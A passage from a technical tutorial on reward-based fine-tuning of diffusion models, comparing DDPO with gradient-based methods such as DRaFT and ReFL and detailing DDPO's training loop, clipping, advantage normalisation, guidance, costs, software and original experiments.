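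They also rewrote the JPEG compression and decompression routines to be differentiable, and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. The model learned to produce plain backgrounds and simple subjects, much as one would expect from training on file size. But this reward measured reconstruction error at a fixed compression ratio of 4, whereas Black and colleagues measured file size in kilobytes. The two measures agree for many images, since plain pictures do well on both. Someone with a strict limit on file size would still have to measure the files afterwards.

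The same method can work for a language model's yes-or-no answer if the user has the weights, because the probability the model assigns to "yes" is differentiable even though the choice of word isn't.

### Memory and instability

Another argument for DDPO applies even when the reward is perfectly smooth. Fan and colleagues considered differentiating through the trajectory for DPOK but decided against it because it would use too much memory and might be numerically unstable. They expected both problems to make high-resolution images difficult.

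Backpropagating from the reward takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every network call between the parameters and the reward. With 50 denoising steps, that means 50 passes through a large network, plus the decoder and the reward model. DDPO also backpropagates through the denoiser at each step it trains on, but it can process one step at a time and free the memory after each.

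The instability comes from the product $A_1 A_2 \cdots A_{t-1}$. If each Jacobian stretched the gradient by 10%, 49 of them would make it about 107 times as long, while if each shrank it by 10%, less than 1% of its length would remain. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, and they differ from one image to the next.

Clark and colleagues reduced memory use with two existing techniques. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original network and trains small additional matrices, which cuts the number of trainable parameters. Gradient checkpointing stores only the latent that enters each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass, which requires extra computation. With both, they could backpropagate through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They called the method DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). Unlike DDPO, it doesn't need a random sampler,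 and they mostly used deterministic DDIM sampling.

Prabhudesai and colleagues developed AlignProp at about the same time, and Lamba and colleagues describe it as a similar combination of adapters and checkpointing. Prabhudesai's team tested it on aesthetic quality, the match between image and text, and control over the number of objects. Because the method accepts any differentiable reward, a user can add several rewards together and train on the sum.

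So memory alone is no longer a decisive reason to choose DDPO. Instability is a more serious obstacle, and the fix for it is surprisingly crude.

### What ignoring the gradient can cost

We can calculate how much noisier a value-based estimate can be in a simple case. Suppose the sampler is a single Gaussian step that draws $x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$ in $d$ dimensions, and the reward is linear, $r = a \cdot x$, for a fixed vector $a$. The expected reward is $a \cdot \mu$, so its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $a$.

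With the reward-gradient method, we write $x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ and differentiate the reward, $a \cdot \mu + \sigma\, a \cdot \epsilon$, with respect to $\mu$. The gradient is exactly $a$ for every sample, so it has no variance.

The score-function estimate, with a constant baseline $b$ subtracted from the reward, is

$$\hat g = (a \cdot x - b)\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best constant is the average reward, $b = a \cdot \mu$, and any other choice adds variance. With it, the estimate simplifies to $\hat g = (a \cdot \epsilon)\,\epsilon$. Choose the axes so that $a$ points along the first one. Then the average squared length of the estimate is

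$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = |a|^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_1^2(\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_d^2)\big] = |a|^2\,(3 + d - 1) = (d+2)\,|a|^2,$$

because the fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3 and the square averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, $|a|^2$, leaves a total variance of $(d+1)\,|a|^2$.

A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, so the variance would be $16{,}385\,|a|^2$. A typical single-sample estimate would be about 128 times as long as the true gradient and almost perpendicular to it. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient's length would take about 1.6 million samples. The noise level $\sigma$ cancels, so adjusting it wouldn't help.

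This calculation is an illustration, not a prediction for DDPO, because it lets every number in the latent move independently. A real denoiser's parameters each affect many positions, prompts and steps, so most random directions cancel before they reach the parameters. In the extreme case of a single parameter that shifts $\mu$ along $a$, the variance is only twice the squared gradient, however many dimensions the image has. Real networks lie somewhere between these cases, and the size of the latent is not enough to determine where. Real rewards are also nonlinear, so reward gradients differ between images, and estimates based on them have variance too.

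### DRaFT against DDPO in 2023

Clark and colleagues compared the methods using the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, and they reported that DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster. If that ratio refers to queries, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 to reach the same score, or about 60 updates at four images per update. A small-scale run of 2,000 updates took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips.

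The DDPO figure came from correspondence with its developers, who reran the experiment because their early implementation of the aesthetic reward had a bug. That makes the comparison fairer than one with the published curve. But it still covers only one reward and a short list of prompts, uses the 2023 version of each method, and measures success by the same reward that both methods were maximising. It's good evidence that gradients save reward queries when the reward is a smooth network, but the factor of 200 probably doesn't apply to other rewards or to today's models.

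### Cutting the chain short

The fastest version of DRaFT computed only part of the gradient. DRaFT-$K$ generates the image with all 50 steps but backpropagates through only the last $K$. In the formula above, this keeps only the contributions of steps 1 to $K$. With $K = 1$, no product of Jacobians remains, and checkpointing becomes unnecessary.

Clark and colleagues tested several values of $K$ by training on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates. The original model scored 0.270 on the test prompts.

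| Steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

A truncated gradient is biased because it leaves out most of the ways the parameters affect the image, but it did much better than the 50-step gradient. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew explosively with $K$, and that beyond about 30 steps they were nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, helped the 50-step version substantially, but that version still did worse than the truncated one. The one-step version performed almost identically with limits from 0.001 to 1,000.

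Training through the last step changes more than the fine details of an image, because the same network performs every step and a change learned at the end also affects the beginning. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching on the trained LoRA matrices for only part of the sampling process. The images changed substantially only when the matrices were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, and using them in early steps also mattered.

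With truncation, a method that uses the reward's gradient can also need less compute per image than DDPO. If DDPO trains on all 50 steps of a trajectory, it needs 50 backward passes through the denoiser for each image. DRaFT-1 needs one, plus one through the decoder and the reward model.

The variant DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to each finished image, denoises it in one step, and computes another reward gradient from the result. Doing this twice per image made learning about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1, took about 10% more computation, and gave the best HPSv2 score in the comparison, 0.354.

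ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, shortens the chain differently. It stops sampling at a random step near the end and predicts the clean image by subtracting all of the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling the result. The reward model scores this prediction, and the gradient passes through a single call of the denoiser. Clark and colleagues' version of ReFL stopped at one of the last 20 of 50 steps. Stopping earlier would be risky, because a one-step prediction from a very noisy image is a blurry average of many possible images, and reward models are trained on finished images. If ReFL always stops at the last step, it is the same method as DRaFT-1. In the HPSv2 test, ReFL scored 0.343, slightly below DRaFT-1.

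### Faster learning, faster collapse

On the animal prompts, Clark and colleagues saw images improve, then collapse into very similar pictures with high scores. They tried randomly disabling parts of the aesthetic predictor during training so that the model couldn't rely on any one feature, but the images collapsed even with 95% disabled. Lamba and colleagues also warn that DRaFT and AlignProp can overfit to the reward model if training runs too long.

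Collapse can happen with reward values as well as reward gradients, because $J(\theta)$ doesn't reward variety. A more efficient optimiser collapses sooner. Clark and colleagues see this as an advantage, because researchers can find and fix a reward's defects quickly. But for a user who only wants a better image model, the useful part of a training run may be short.

One-step training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while one-step training on PickScore raised it by only 0.018. If both reward models measured the same quality, the two gains should be closer, so some of the improvement was probably specific to the reward model used in training.

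The larger training runs changed the content of the images. After training on a mixture of three rewards and a large set of prompts, the model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. It also drew detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple style.

### Learned substitutes for missing gradients

When a reward has no gradient, one can train a differentiable network to approximate it and use that network's gradients instead. Lamba and colleagues give LaSRO (latent space reward optimisation, 2025) as the main example. LaSRO uses such a network to train models that generate an image in only one or two steps.

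A surrogate adds a source of error because it can have accurate values but inaccurate slopes. Suppose the true reward is $x$ and the surrogate is $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Their values never differ by more than 0.01, but the true slope is 1 everywhere, while the surrogate's slope varies between −9 and 11. Training on the surrogate's gradient could easily lower the true reward. The surrogate must also stay accurate as the generator begins to produce images unlike those it was trained on. DDPO with the original reward avoids both problems but needs more reward queries.

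Human ratings are the hardest case, because each query takes a person's time. In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion on about 500 ratings per task. In each round, a person sorts a batch of generated images into good and bad and picks the best one. A small network learns to place good images near the best one and bad images farther away. The reward for an image is its similarity to the best image in this learned space, and DDPO uses that reward to update the model. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced good images. On correcting deformed body parts, HERO needed a quarter of the feedback required by D3PO, an earlier method for live human feedback.

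They chose DDPO because human feedback isn't differentiable. But their similarity score is the output of a neural network, so it has a gradient, and they could have tried DRaFT on it. It is unclear whether that would have worked better. A few hundred ratings give some information about which images are good but very little about how quality changes between them, which may be a reason to trust the score's values more than its gradient.

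### One framework for both families

Work from 2026 treats the choice less as a matter of principle. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, showed that DDPO, DPOK, DRaFT, ReFL and several other methods fit one regression problem. Leaving out weights and a term that keeps updates small, the loss at each step is

$$\big\|\, s_\theta(x_t) - \big(s_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t) + \Psi_t\big) \,\big\|^2.$$

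Here $s_\theta$ and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the image scores (rescaled noise predictions) of the trained and original models, and $\Psi_t$ is the direction in which a noisy image should move to get a higher reward. Nobody can compute this direction exactly, so every method estimates it. DRaFT and ReFL use first-order estimates, which contain the reward's gradient. DDPO uses a zeroth-order estimate, the reward multiplied by the noise.

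DDPO's estimate is unbiased but has very high variance when little noise remains in the image. When a lot of noise remains, gradients taken from one-step predictions have low variance but a large bias, because the prediction is so blurry. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, where DDPO-style estimates needed many more samples and subtracting the average reward reduced their error with no downside. With few samples, scoring an early prediction could beat completing the whole trajectory, despite the greater bias.

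This matters for the choice of method because the layout of an image forms early, while much noise remains. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested first-order methods on rewards for attractiveness, where errors in the early steps do little harm. When they trained several such methods on prompts that also require the right content, performance dropped sharply. They fixed this by taking the reward's gradient at the finished image and giving the early steps more weight. This still avoids the full product of Jacobians, so it is also an approximation.

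Lee and colleagues also improved value-based training by generating more continuations at the steps where extra samples help most. Their version scored 0.97 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, with an estimated fifth of the training used by TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier value-based method. The comparison is approximate because they reconstructed TempFlow-GRPO's curve from a published figure instead of rerunning the method. Still, the result shows that value-based training remains competitive on tasks where correct content matters more than style. For differentiable rewards, they suggest combining estimates based on reward values and reward gradients, which might give a better compromise than either alone.

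### Choosing a method

| The task | Where to start | Main reason or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is a neural network with available weights, and mostly concerns style | Reward gradients through the last one to five steps | Needs far fewer reward queries, but images may soon become alike |
| The reward is a neural network and mostly concerns layout, counting or spatial relations | Try both; avoid relying on one-step predictions from very noisy images | The decisive steps come early, where those predictions are biased |
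| The reward involves rounding or counting, and a smooth substitute exists | Reward gradients on the substitute | The substitute may favour different images, so check results with the original measure |
| The reward involves rounding or counting, and the exact measure matters | DDPO or a value-based successor | Works with jumps, but needs many queries |
| A remote language model returns only a verdict | DDPO or a value-based successor | No gradient is available, and queries may cost money |
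| People rate images during training | Learn a reward from the ratings, then use DDPO | A few hundred ratings may give useful values but unreliable slopes |
| Memory is short | DDPO, or reward gradients through the last step only | Backpropagation through the whole chain needs checkpointing and can be unstable |

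## Running the training loop

A DDPO run alternates between generating images and updating the model on them. In each round, the program generates a small batch, makes a few updates and discards the batch. The policy gradient needs images from the current model, or from one very close to it, so the program can't keep training on a fixed dataset the way ordinary diffusion training does.

### One iteration

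The procedure and batch sizes below come from Black and colleagues. The symbol $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the parameters at the start of the iteration.

1. Draw 256 prompts at random from the prompt list.
2. Generate one image per prompt with the parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$. At every denoising step, store $x_t$, $x_{t-1}$ and the log-probability $\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$.
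3. Decode the finished latents and compute the reward of each image.
4. Turn each reward into an advantage $\hat A$ by subtracting the mean reward for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Split the 256 images into four minibatches of 64.
6. For each minibatch in turn:
   1. Run the network on every stored $x_t$ and compute the log-probability of the stored $x_{t-1}$ under the current parameters $\theta$.
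   2. Divide the new probability by the old one to get the importance ratio.
   3. Add up the gradients of the clipped objective (explained below) over all 64 images and all 50 steps.
   4. Update $\theta$.
7. Discard the images and return to line 1, until the budget of reward queries runs out.

Line 6 recalculates how probable the sampler's earlier steps are now, without generating new ones. The program stored the old log-probabilities in line 2, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model for this.

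Storing whole trajectories takes little memory. Each one contains 51 latents (the starting noise and the result of every step), so at two bytes per number all 256 trajectories take about 430 MB. The network's large intermediate results don't have to be kept after sampling, because line 6 recomputes them one step at a time.

### Reusing images for several updates

The basic version, DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$, makes one update from all 256 images. It can't reuse them for another because the gradient formula applies only to images sampled from the current model. The second version, DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$, makes four updates from the same images using importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another.

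Each sample gets a weight, its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Take the earlier model that draws a plain cat, with a reward of −40, a quarter of the time and a detailed cat, with a reward of −120, otherwise. Suppose training raises the share of plain cats to three quarters. A plain image from the old model then has a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a detailed one has a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The weighted average over the old images is

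$$0.25 \times 3 \times (-40) + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-120) = -60,$$

which is the new model's expected reward, although the new model hasn't generated a single image.

DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ applies such weights to individual denoising steps. The importance ratio of a step is

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)},$$

and the gradient estimate becomes

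$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\left[\, r(x_0, c)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t(\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

At the first of the four updates, $\theta$ equals $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so every ratio is 1 and the formula is the same as for DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$. The ratios start to matter at the second update. Each image belongs to only one minibatch, so its ratios differ from 1 only because of earlier updates on other images.

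Black and colleagues write the formula above with an equals sign instead of ≈, but the two sides are equal only at $\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$. Each step's ratio corrects only for the change in the probability of moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. Changes in the earlier steps, which determine the probability of reaching $x_t$, and in the later steps, which lead from $x_{t-1}$ to the reward, are left uncorrected. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all 50 steps together and apply the product to every term.

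The two-step sampler from the earlier example is simple enough to show how large the error is. The mean of each step is $\theta x_t$, the starting value is 1.0 and the reward is $40x_0 - 5$, so the exact derivative of the expected reward is $80\theta$. Suppose the stored trajectories come from $\theta_{\text{old}} = 0.5$ and the parameter has since risen to 0.6, a deliberately large change. Averaged over infinitely many stored trajectories, the estimates of the derivative at 0.6 are:

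| Weight on the stored trajectories | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Each step's own ratio, as in DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ | 40 |
| Product of both ratios | 48 (exact) |

The per-step estimate is 40 for any new $\theta$, because 40 is the exact value at the old $\theta$. Each of the two steps contributes 20 instead of the correct 24. The first step's contribution is too low because the stored second steps multiply its result by 0.5 on average, while the new model would multiply it by 0.6. The second step's contribution is too low because the stored states average 0.5, while the new model's would average 0.6.

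Multiplying all the ratios is exact but impractical, because over 50 steps the product varies so widely between trajectories that a few of them would dominate the average. Other policy-gradient methods use the same approximation. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, an annotated implementation of the algorithm from which DDPO takes its clipping, assumes that the old and new models visit similar states and notes that their KL divergence bounds the resulting error. The approximation is therefore good as long as the model changes very little within an iteration.

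### Clipping

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, discourages large changes by cutting off the benefit of making them. DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ borrows its objective, to be maximised, which for a single denoising step is

$$L_t(\theta) = \min\Big(\rho_t \hat A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,\hat A\Big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and $\delta$ is the clip range. Black and colleagues set $\delta = 0.0001$, so the interval runs from 0.9999 to 1.0001. When the clipped argument of the minimum is smaller, $L_t$ is constant and its gradient is zero. Otherwise, the gradient is $\hat A\,\rho_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, as in the DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ formula.

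| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.00015 | 1.00015 | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | zero |
| +1 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | remains |
| −1 | 1.00015 | −1.00015 | −1.0001 | −1.00015 | remains |
| −1 | 0.9998 | −0.9998 | −0.9999 | −0.9999 | zero |

When the advantage is positive, training should make the step more probable. At a ratio of 1.00015, earlier updates have already raised its probability by more than the clip range allows, so the step stops contributing to the update. At 0.9998, they have lowered its probability by more than the clip range, but the gradient remains so that training can correct this. The formula takes a minimum to keep this gradient, which clipping the ratio alone would remove. When the advantage is negative, the step contributes at 1.00015 but not at 0.9998.

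Even with clipping, ratios can leave the interval. All 3,200 steps in a minibatch (64 images times 50 steps) share the same network, so gradients from the other steps can push a clipped step's ratio further out.

### Why the clip range is so small

A clipping range of 0.0001 is unusually small. Thinking Machines fixes it at 0.2 in Tinker, its service for training language models, so a token can become 20% more probable before clipping takes effect. Black and colleagues report that DDPO needs a much smaller range than standard reinforcement-learning tasks, but don't say why.

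A possible explanation is that the code averages the terms of a latent's log-density instead of summing them. A latent contains 16,384 numbers, each of which contributes one term, and Black and metric-space (2023) take the mean of these terms in *modeling_sd_base.py*. (A programmer with the user name metric-space contributed this port of Black's PyTorch code to a Hugging Face library.) The paper doesn't mention averaging, but the library uses the same clip range as the paper, so the original experiments probably averaged too.

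Dividing the log-probabilities by 16,384 means that the ratio in the program is the 16,384th root of the true one:

| Ratio in the program | True ratio for the whole latent |
|---|---|
| 0.9998 | 0.04 |
| 0.9999 | 0.19 |
| 1.0001 | 5.1 |
| 1.00015 | 12 |
| 1.2 | a number with nearly 1,300 digits |

The clip range of 0.0001 is less strict than it looks, because the program averages the log-probability terms instead of summing them. A denoising step can become about five times as probable, or a fifth as probable, before clipping applies. With averaging, a range of 0.2 would never have any effect. If the program summed the terms and kept 0.0001, nearly every step would reach the limit after a tiny update.

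The clipping range is still tight in terms of how far the network's output can move. If an update moves the mean $\mu_\theta$ a fraction $f$ of the way towards the latent that the sampler drew, the averaged log-ratio rises by about $f$, so clipping begins once the mean has moved 0.01% of the way. If the log-probabilities were summed instead of averaged, clipping would begin at about six billionths of the way.

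Because of the averaging, the ratios also hardly reweight the steps. A step that has become 5.1 times as probable should count 5.1 times as much in the importance-sampling formula, but the program gives it a weight of 1.0001. Almost the only effect of the ratio in this code is to trigger clipping. The second, third and fourth updates do almost no importance sampling and are practically score-function updates on slightly outdated images, like the row without weights in the table for the two-step sampler. This is probably harmless if the model changes very little in four updates.

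The gradient shrinks by the same factor of 16,384. A constant factor like this mostly cancels in AdamW, the optimiser that Black and colleagues used, because AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a close parallel in language-model training, takes a geometric mean of the ratios over all the tokens in a text, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists clip ranges of 0.0003 and 0.0004 for GSPO.

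A custom implementation also has to compute the ratios in single precision. Half-precision numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so they can't represent a ratio of 1.0001.

### Turning rewards into advantages

Suppose a batch contains two images for an easy prompt, with rewards of 8 and 7, and two for a hard prompt, with rewards of 3 and 2. The four rewards have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.55. Per-prompt normalisation instead uses a mean of 7.5 for the easy prompt and 2.5 for the hard one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

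| Image | Reward | Advantage, shared mean | Advantage, per-prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better | 8 | +1.18 | +1 |
| Easy prompt, worse | 7 | +0.78 | −1 |
| Hard prompt, better | 3 | −0.78 | +1 |
| Hard prompt, worse | 2 | −1.18 | −1 |

With a shared mean, the update makes the worse image of the easy prompt more probable and the better image of the hard prompt less probable. The advantages mostly reflect which prompt each image came from, which the model can't change because the program draws the prompts. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt removes this part of the reward and leaves only the comparison between images from the same prompt.

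Subtracting a shared mean from every reward doesn't change the gradient on average. Over many images, the pushes towards both images of the easy prompt would cancel except for the difference between them. But a batch has only a few images per prompt, so the part that should cancel remains as noise, which in this example is larger than the useful part.

Dividing by a per-prompt standard deviation, unlike subtracting a mean, changes what the model learns. If two images for a prompt score 7.51 and 7.49, they get advantages of +1 and −1, so a difference of 0.02, which may just be reward model error, has as much influence as a difference of 1 for another prompt. But the division also makes the method insensitive to the reward's units, so Black and colleagues could use one learning rate and one clip range for both file sizes of around a hundred kilobytes and aesthetic scores between 1 and 10.

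One batch is too small for reliable statistics on each prompt. With 398 animal names and 256 images per iteration, each name comes up 0.64 times per iteration on average. If a name comes up only once, its image's reward equals the mean, so the advantage is always zero. Black and colleagues therefore kept a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt across iterations. The TRL library (described below) leaves per-prompt statistics off by default. When they are on, it stores the last 16 rewards for each prompt unless the user changes the setting. Collecting 16 rewards per prompt takes about 25 iterations with 398 prompts, but only three with the 45 animals of the aesthetic experiment. Until a prompt has enough rewards, the program has to use other statistics, such as those of the whole batch.

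A running mean also lags behind the model. If images of a wolf used to score 5.0 and now score about 5.5, nearly all the new ones count as better than average until the old rewards leave the buffer. This lag adds the same kind of noise as a shared mean, and it gets worse with more prompts. *PRDP* (Deng, 2024) found DDPO stable on about 400 prompts but unstable on larger sets.

### Guidance during training

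Black and colleagues sampled with classifier-free guidance at a weight of 5, so the Gaussian that produced $x_{t-1}$ was centred on the guided mean. The log-probabilities in lines 2 and 6 of the procedure must use this mean too. If line 6 used the prediction for the prompt without guidance, it would evaluate the step under a different Gaussian from the one that generated it. The ratios would differ from 1 before the first update, and the difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ would include the shift from guidance as well as the random noise that DDPO learns from.

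There is also a practical danger. Suppose that at one position in the latent the network predicts 0.10 without the prompt and 0.12 with it. The guided prediction is

$$0.10 + 5 \times (0.12 - 0.10) = 0.20.$$

If training raises the prediction for the prompt by 0.01, to 0.13, and leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.10, the guided prediction used by the sampler rises by 0.05, to 0.25. If both predictions rise by 0.01, the guided prediction rises by only 0.01.

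When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance deteriorated quickly after the first round of sampling and training. They suspect that each update makes the guidance weight less suited to the network, which then generates worse images for the next round of training. Ordinary diffusion training keeps the predictions with and without the prompt compatible by blanking out the prompt some of the time. That makes little sense here because the reward may depend on the prompt. They instead fixed the weight at 5 and trained the guided prediction, which combines the two. The gradient then reaches the network through both predictions, multiplied by 5 for the one with the prompt and by −4 for the one without.

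They published a test of guided training only for the threshold version of reward-weighted regression, not for DDPO. Guided training made no difference after a single round but was essential in later ones. For DDPO, which goes through many more rounds, the log-probabilities are sufficient reason to train with guidance, because without it the program would compute the gradient for a different sampler from the one that generated the images.

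Guidance doubles the computation in both sampling and training, because each denoising step takes two network evaluations. It also ties the fine-tuned model to the guidance weight used in training. In the port by Black and metric-space, the image-generation function defaults to a weight of 7.5 and adds no noise to the steps, whereas the trainer defaults to a weight of 5 and full noise. A user who fine-tunes a model and then generates images with the defaults is therefore using a somewhat different sampler from the one that DDPO trained.

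### Settings and cost

Black and colleagues used the same settings for all their main experiments.

| Setting | DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ |
|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Trained part | denoising network; text encoder and autoencoder stay frozen |
| Denoising steps | 50 |
| Guidance weight | 5.0 |
| Images per iteration | 256 |
| Updates per iteration | 4, from 64 images each |
| Optimiser | AdamW, weight decay 0.0001 |
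| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Maximum gradient length | 1.0 |
| Clip range | 0.0001 |

DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ uses the same settings, except that it makes one update from all 256 images and has no clip range. DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ did slightly better, which Black and colleagues attribute to its larger number of updates.

The DDPO paper also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to compare its results with DPOK's. For that experiment, it raised the learning rate thirtyfold, to 0.0003, because LoRA needed a higher rate to match full fine-tuning.

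A budget of 50,000 reward queries covers about 195 iterations and 780 updates. That is very few updates for a network of this size, but each one takes a lot of computation. Generating the images for one iteration takes 256 × 50 = 12,800 denoising steps, or 25,600 network evaluations with guidance. Training then runs a forward and backward pass on each of those 12,800 steps. Over the whole run, the sampler performs about 2.5 million denoising steps.

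A run of 50,000 images took about four hours on a Google TPU v4-64, a cluster of specialised processors. That is roughly 3.5 images per second, including training. When a vision-language model provided the reward, it needed a separate machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs.

Few people have such a cluster. Black (2023) released *ddpo-pytorch*, a version for ordinary GPUs that uses LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion in less than 10 GB of memory. His own experiments used eight A100s and took about four hours per 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the procedure above.

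On a 10 GB GPU, finishing a useful run is harder than fitting the program into memory. To match the original batch sizes on a single small GPU, one would generate 256 batches of one image each and accumulate gradients over 64 images before each update. The result should be nearly the same as on a large machine, but generating the images one at a time takes longer. Black and colleagues report that an A100 generates one image in four seconds. At that speed, 50,000 images would take about 56 hours, not counting training, and a 10 GB card would normally be slower.

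### Software

Black warns that his program's default settings are only for getting it running quickly, and he doesn't expect good results without many more images per epoch. The same applies to the defaults in TRL, a reinforcement learning library from Hugging Face, which hosts models and maintains open-source software for them. Hugging Face's *Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization* documents the library's `DDPOTrainer` as of April 2025. The trainer supported only Stable Diffusion models at that time, and the guide recommended an A100 GPU for its example script.

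| | Black and colleagues | TRL defaults on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Images per iteration | 256 | 2 |
| Images per update | 64 | 1 |
| Iterations | about 195 | 100 |
| Total images | about 50,000 | 200 |
| Per-prompt statistics | yes | no |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (full network) | 0.0003 (LoRA) |
| Clip range | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Limit on advantages | none reported | ±5 |

The trainer's default settings work badly together. When only two images have their rewards normalized together, they always get equal and opposite advantages, however small the difference in reward. If they come from different prompts, training usually reinforces the image from the easier prompt and suppresses the other. A run with the default settings that shows no improvement is therefore almost no evidence about how well DDPO works. The limit of ±5 on advantages is a useful addition because a prompt whose stored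 rewards are nearly identical has a tiny standard deviation, so a single unusual image could otherwise dominate an update.

According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.24.0 of TRL removed `DDPOTrainer` along with the trainer for AlignProp, the method based on reward gradients. In June 2026, the library's overview page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, listed no DDPO trainer, even among the experimental ones. But in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Reinforcement learning training with DDPO*, a page in the documentation for its image-generation library Diffusers, still described the removed class as the way to run the algorithm.

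TRL versions older than 0.24.0 and Black's repository can both run DDPO on Stable Diffusion. The repository's code dates from 2023 and may need equally old versions of its dependencies. Maintained software now implements DDPO's successors instead. For example, Bytedance's *Source code for verl_omni.trainer.diffusion.ray_diffusion_trainer* (2026) contains a trainer for Flow-GRPO.

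## What the original experiments found

Black and colleagues ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four rewards.

| Task | Training prompts | Reward | How the images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | 398 animal names from ImageNet | small JPEG file | backgrounds vanished and the remaining subject became smooth |
| Incompressibility | the same 398 names | large JPEG file | high-frequency noise and sharp edges appeared |
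| Aesthetic quality | 45 common animals | LAION aesthetic predictor | naturalistic pictures turned into artwork |
| Prompt alignment | the same 45 animals, each with three activities | match between the prompt and an automatic description of the image | animals did what the prompt asked more often, in a cartoon-like style |

The two file-size tasks, compressibility and incompressibility, are the clearest test of the optimiser because file size can be measured objectively. DDPO improved scores on both, so the gains cannot be explained simply by repeated training on the model's own output making pictures plainer. Plainer pictures would have improved compressibility but worsened incompressibility.

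The sample images show each model at a favourable point in training. For each method, Black and colleagues inspected the saved versions of the model by hand and chose the last one before the images began to deteriorate. They did not select the reward curves this way.

### DDPO against reward-weighted regression

The main comparison covers four methods on the first three tasks. Two are versions of DDPO. DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ makes four updates per batch of 256 images, and DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ makes one. The other two are versions of reward-weighted regression (RWR), one with exponential weights and one with threshold weights. Black and colleagues plotted the reward each method reached against the number of reward queries. Both versions of DDPO clearly beat both versions of RWR on all three tasks. DDPO$_{\mathrm{IS}}$ finished slightly ahead of DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$, and the two versions of RWR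 performed about equally well.

They counted queries because evaluating the reward is the bottleneck in many applications. That is true when the reward comes from human ratings or a large vision-language model, but measuring the size of a JPEG file takes almost no time, so computing time would be a more natural measure for two of these three tasks. The methods look similar on that measure, since 50,000 images took about four hours with either, although RWR ran on an older generation of Google's TPU chips and in a cluster of a different size.

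A bigger complication is that DDPO and RWR differ in two ways. DDPO follows the policy gradient, while RWR uses a weighted denoising loss, and DDPO trains on images from a much more recent version of the model. With 50,000 queries, RWR goes through five rounds of 10,000 images, and by the end of each round it is training on images generated 400 updates earlier. DDPO goes through about 195 rounds of 256 images. Its advantage could in principle come entirely from using more recent images.

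Black and colleagues tested this by varying how often RWR alternates between generating images and training on them. At one extreme, all the images came from the original model, as in the single-round method that Kimin Lee's group published in February 2023. In the other settings, they split the same total number of images among several rounds and generated each round's images with the latest model. More rounds helped up to a point and then hurt. RWR did not reach DDPO's eventual reward at any setting.

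This is good evidence that stale images don't explain the whole gap, but the test also changed how often RWR reused each image, because the number of images per round fell while the number of updates stayed the same. With 400 updates of 128 images each, RWR passes over a set of 10,000 images about five times, but over a set of 1,000 about 51 times. DDPO uses each image in exactly one update. RWR may therefore have deteriorated at high frequencies because it was memorising small sets of images, and a version with fewer updates per round might have done better.

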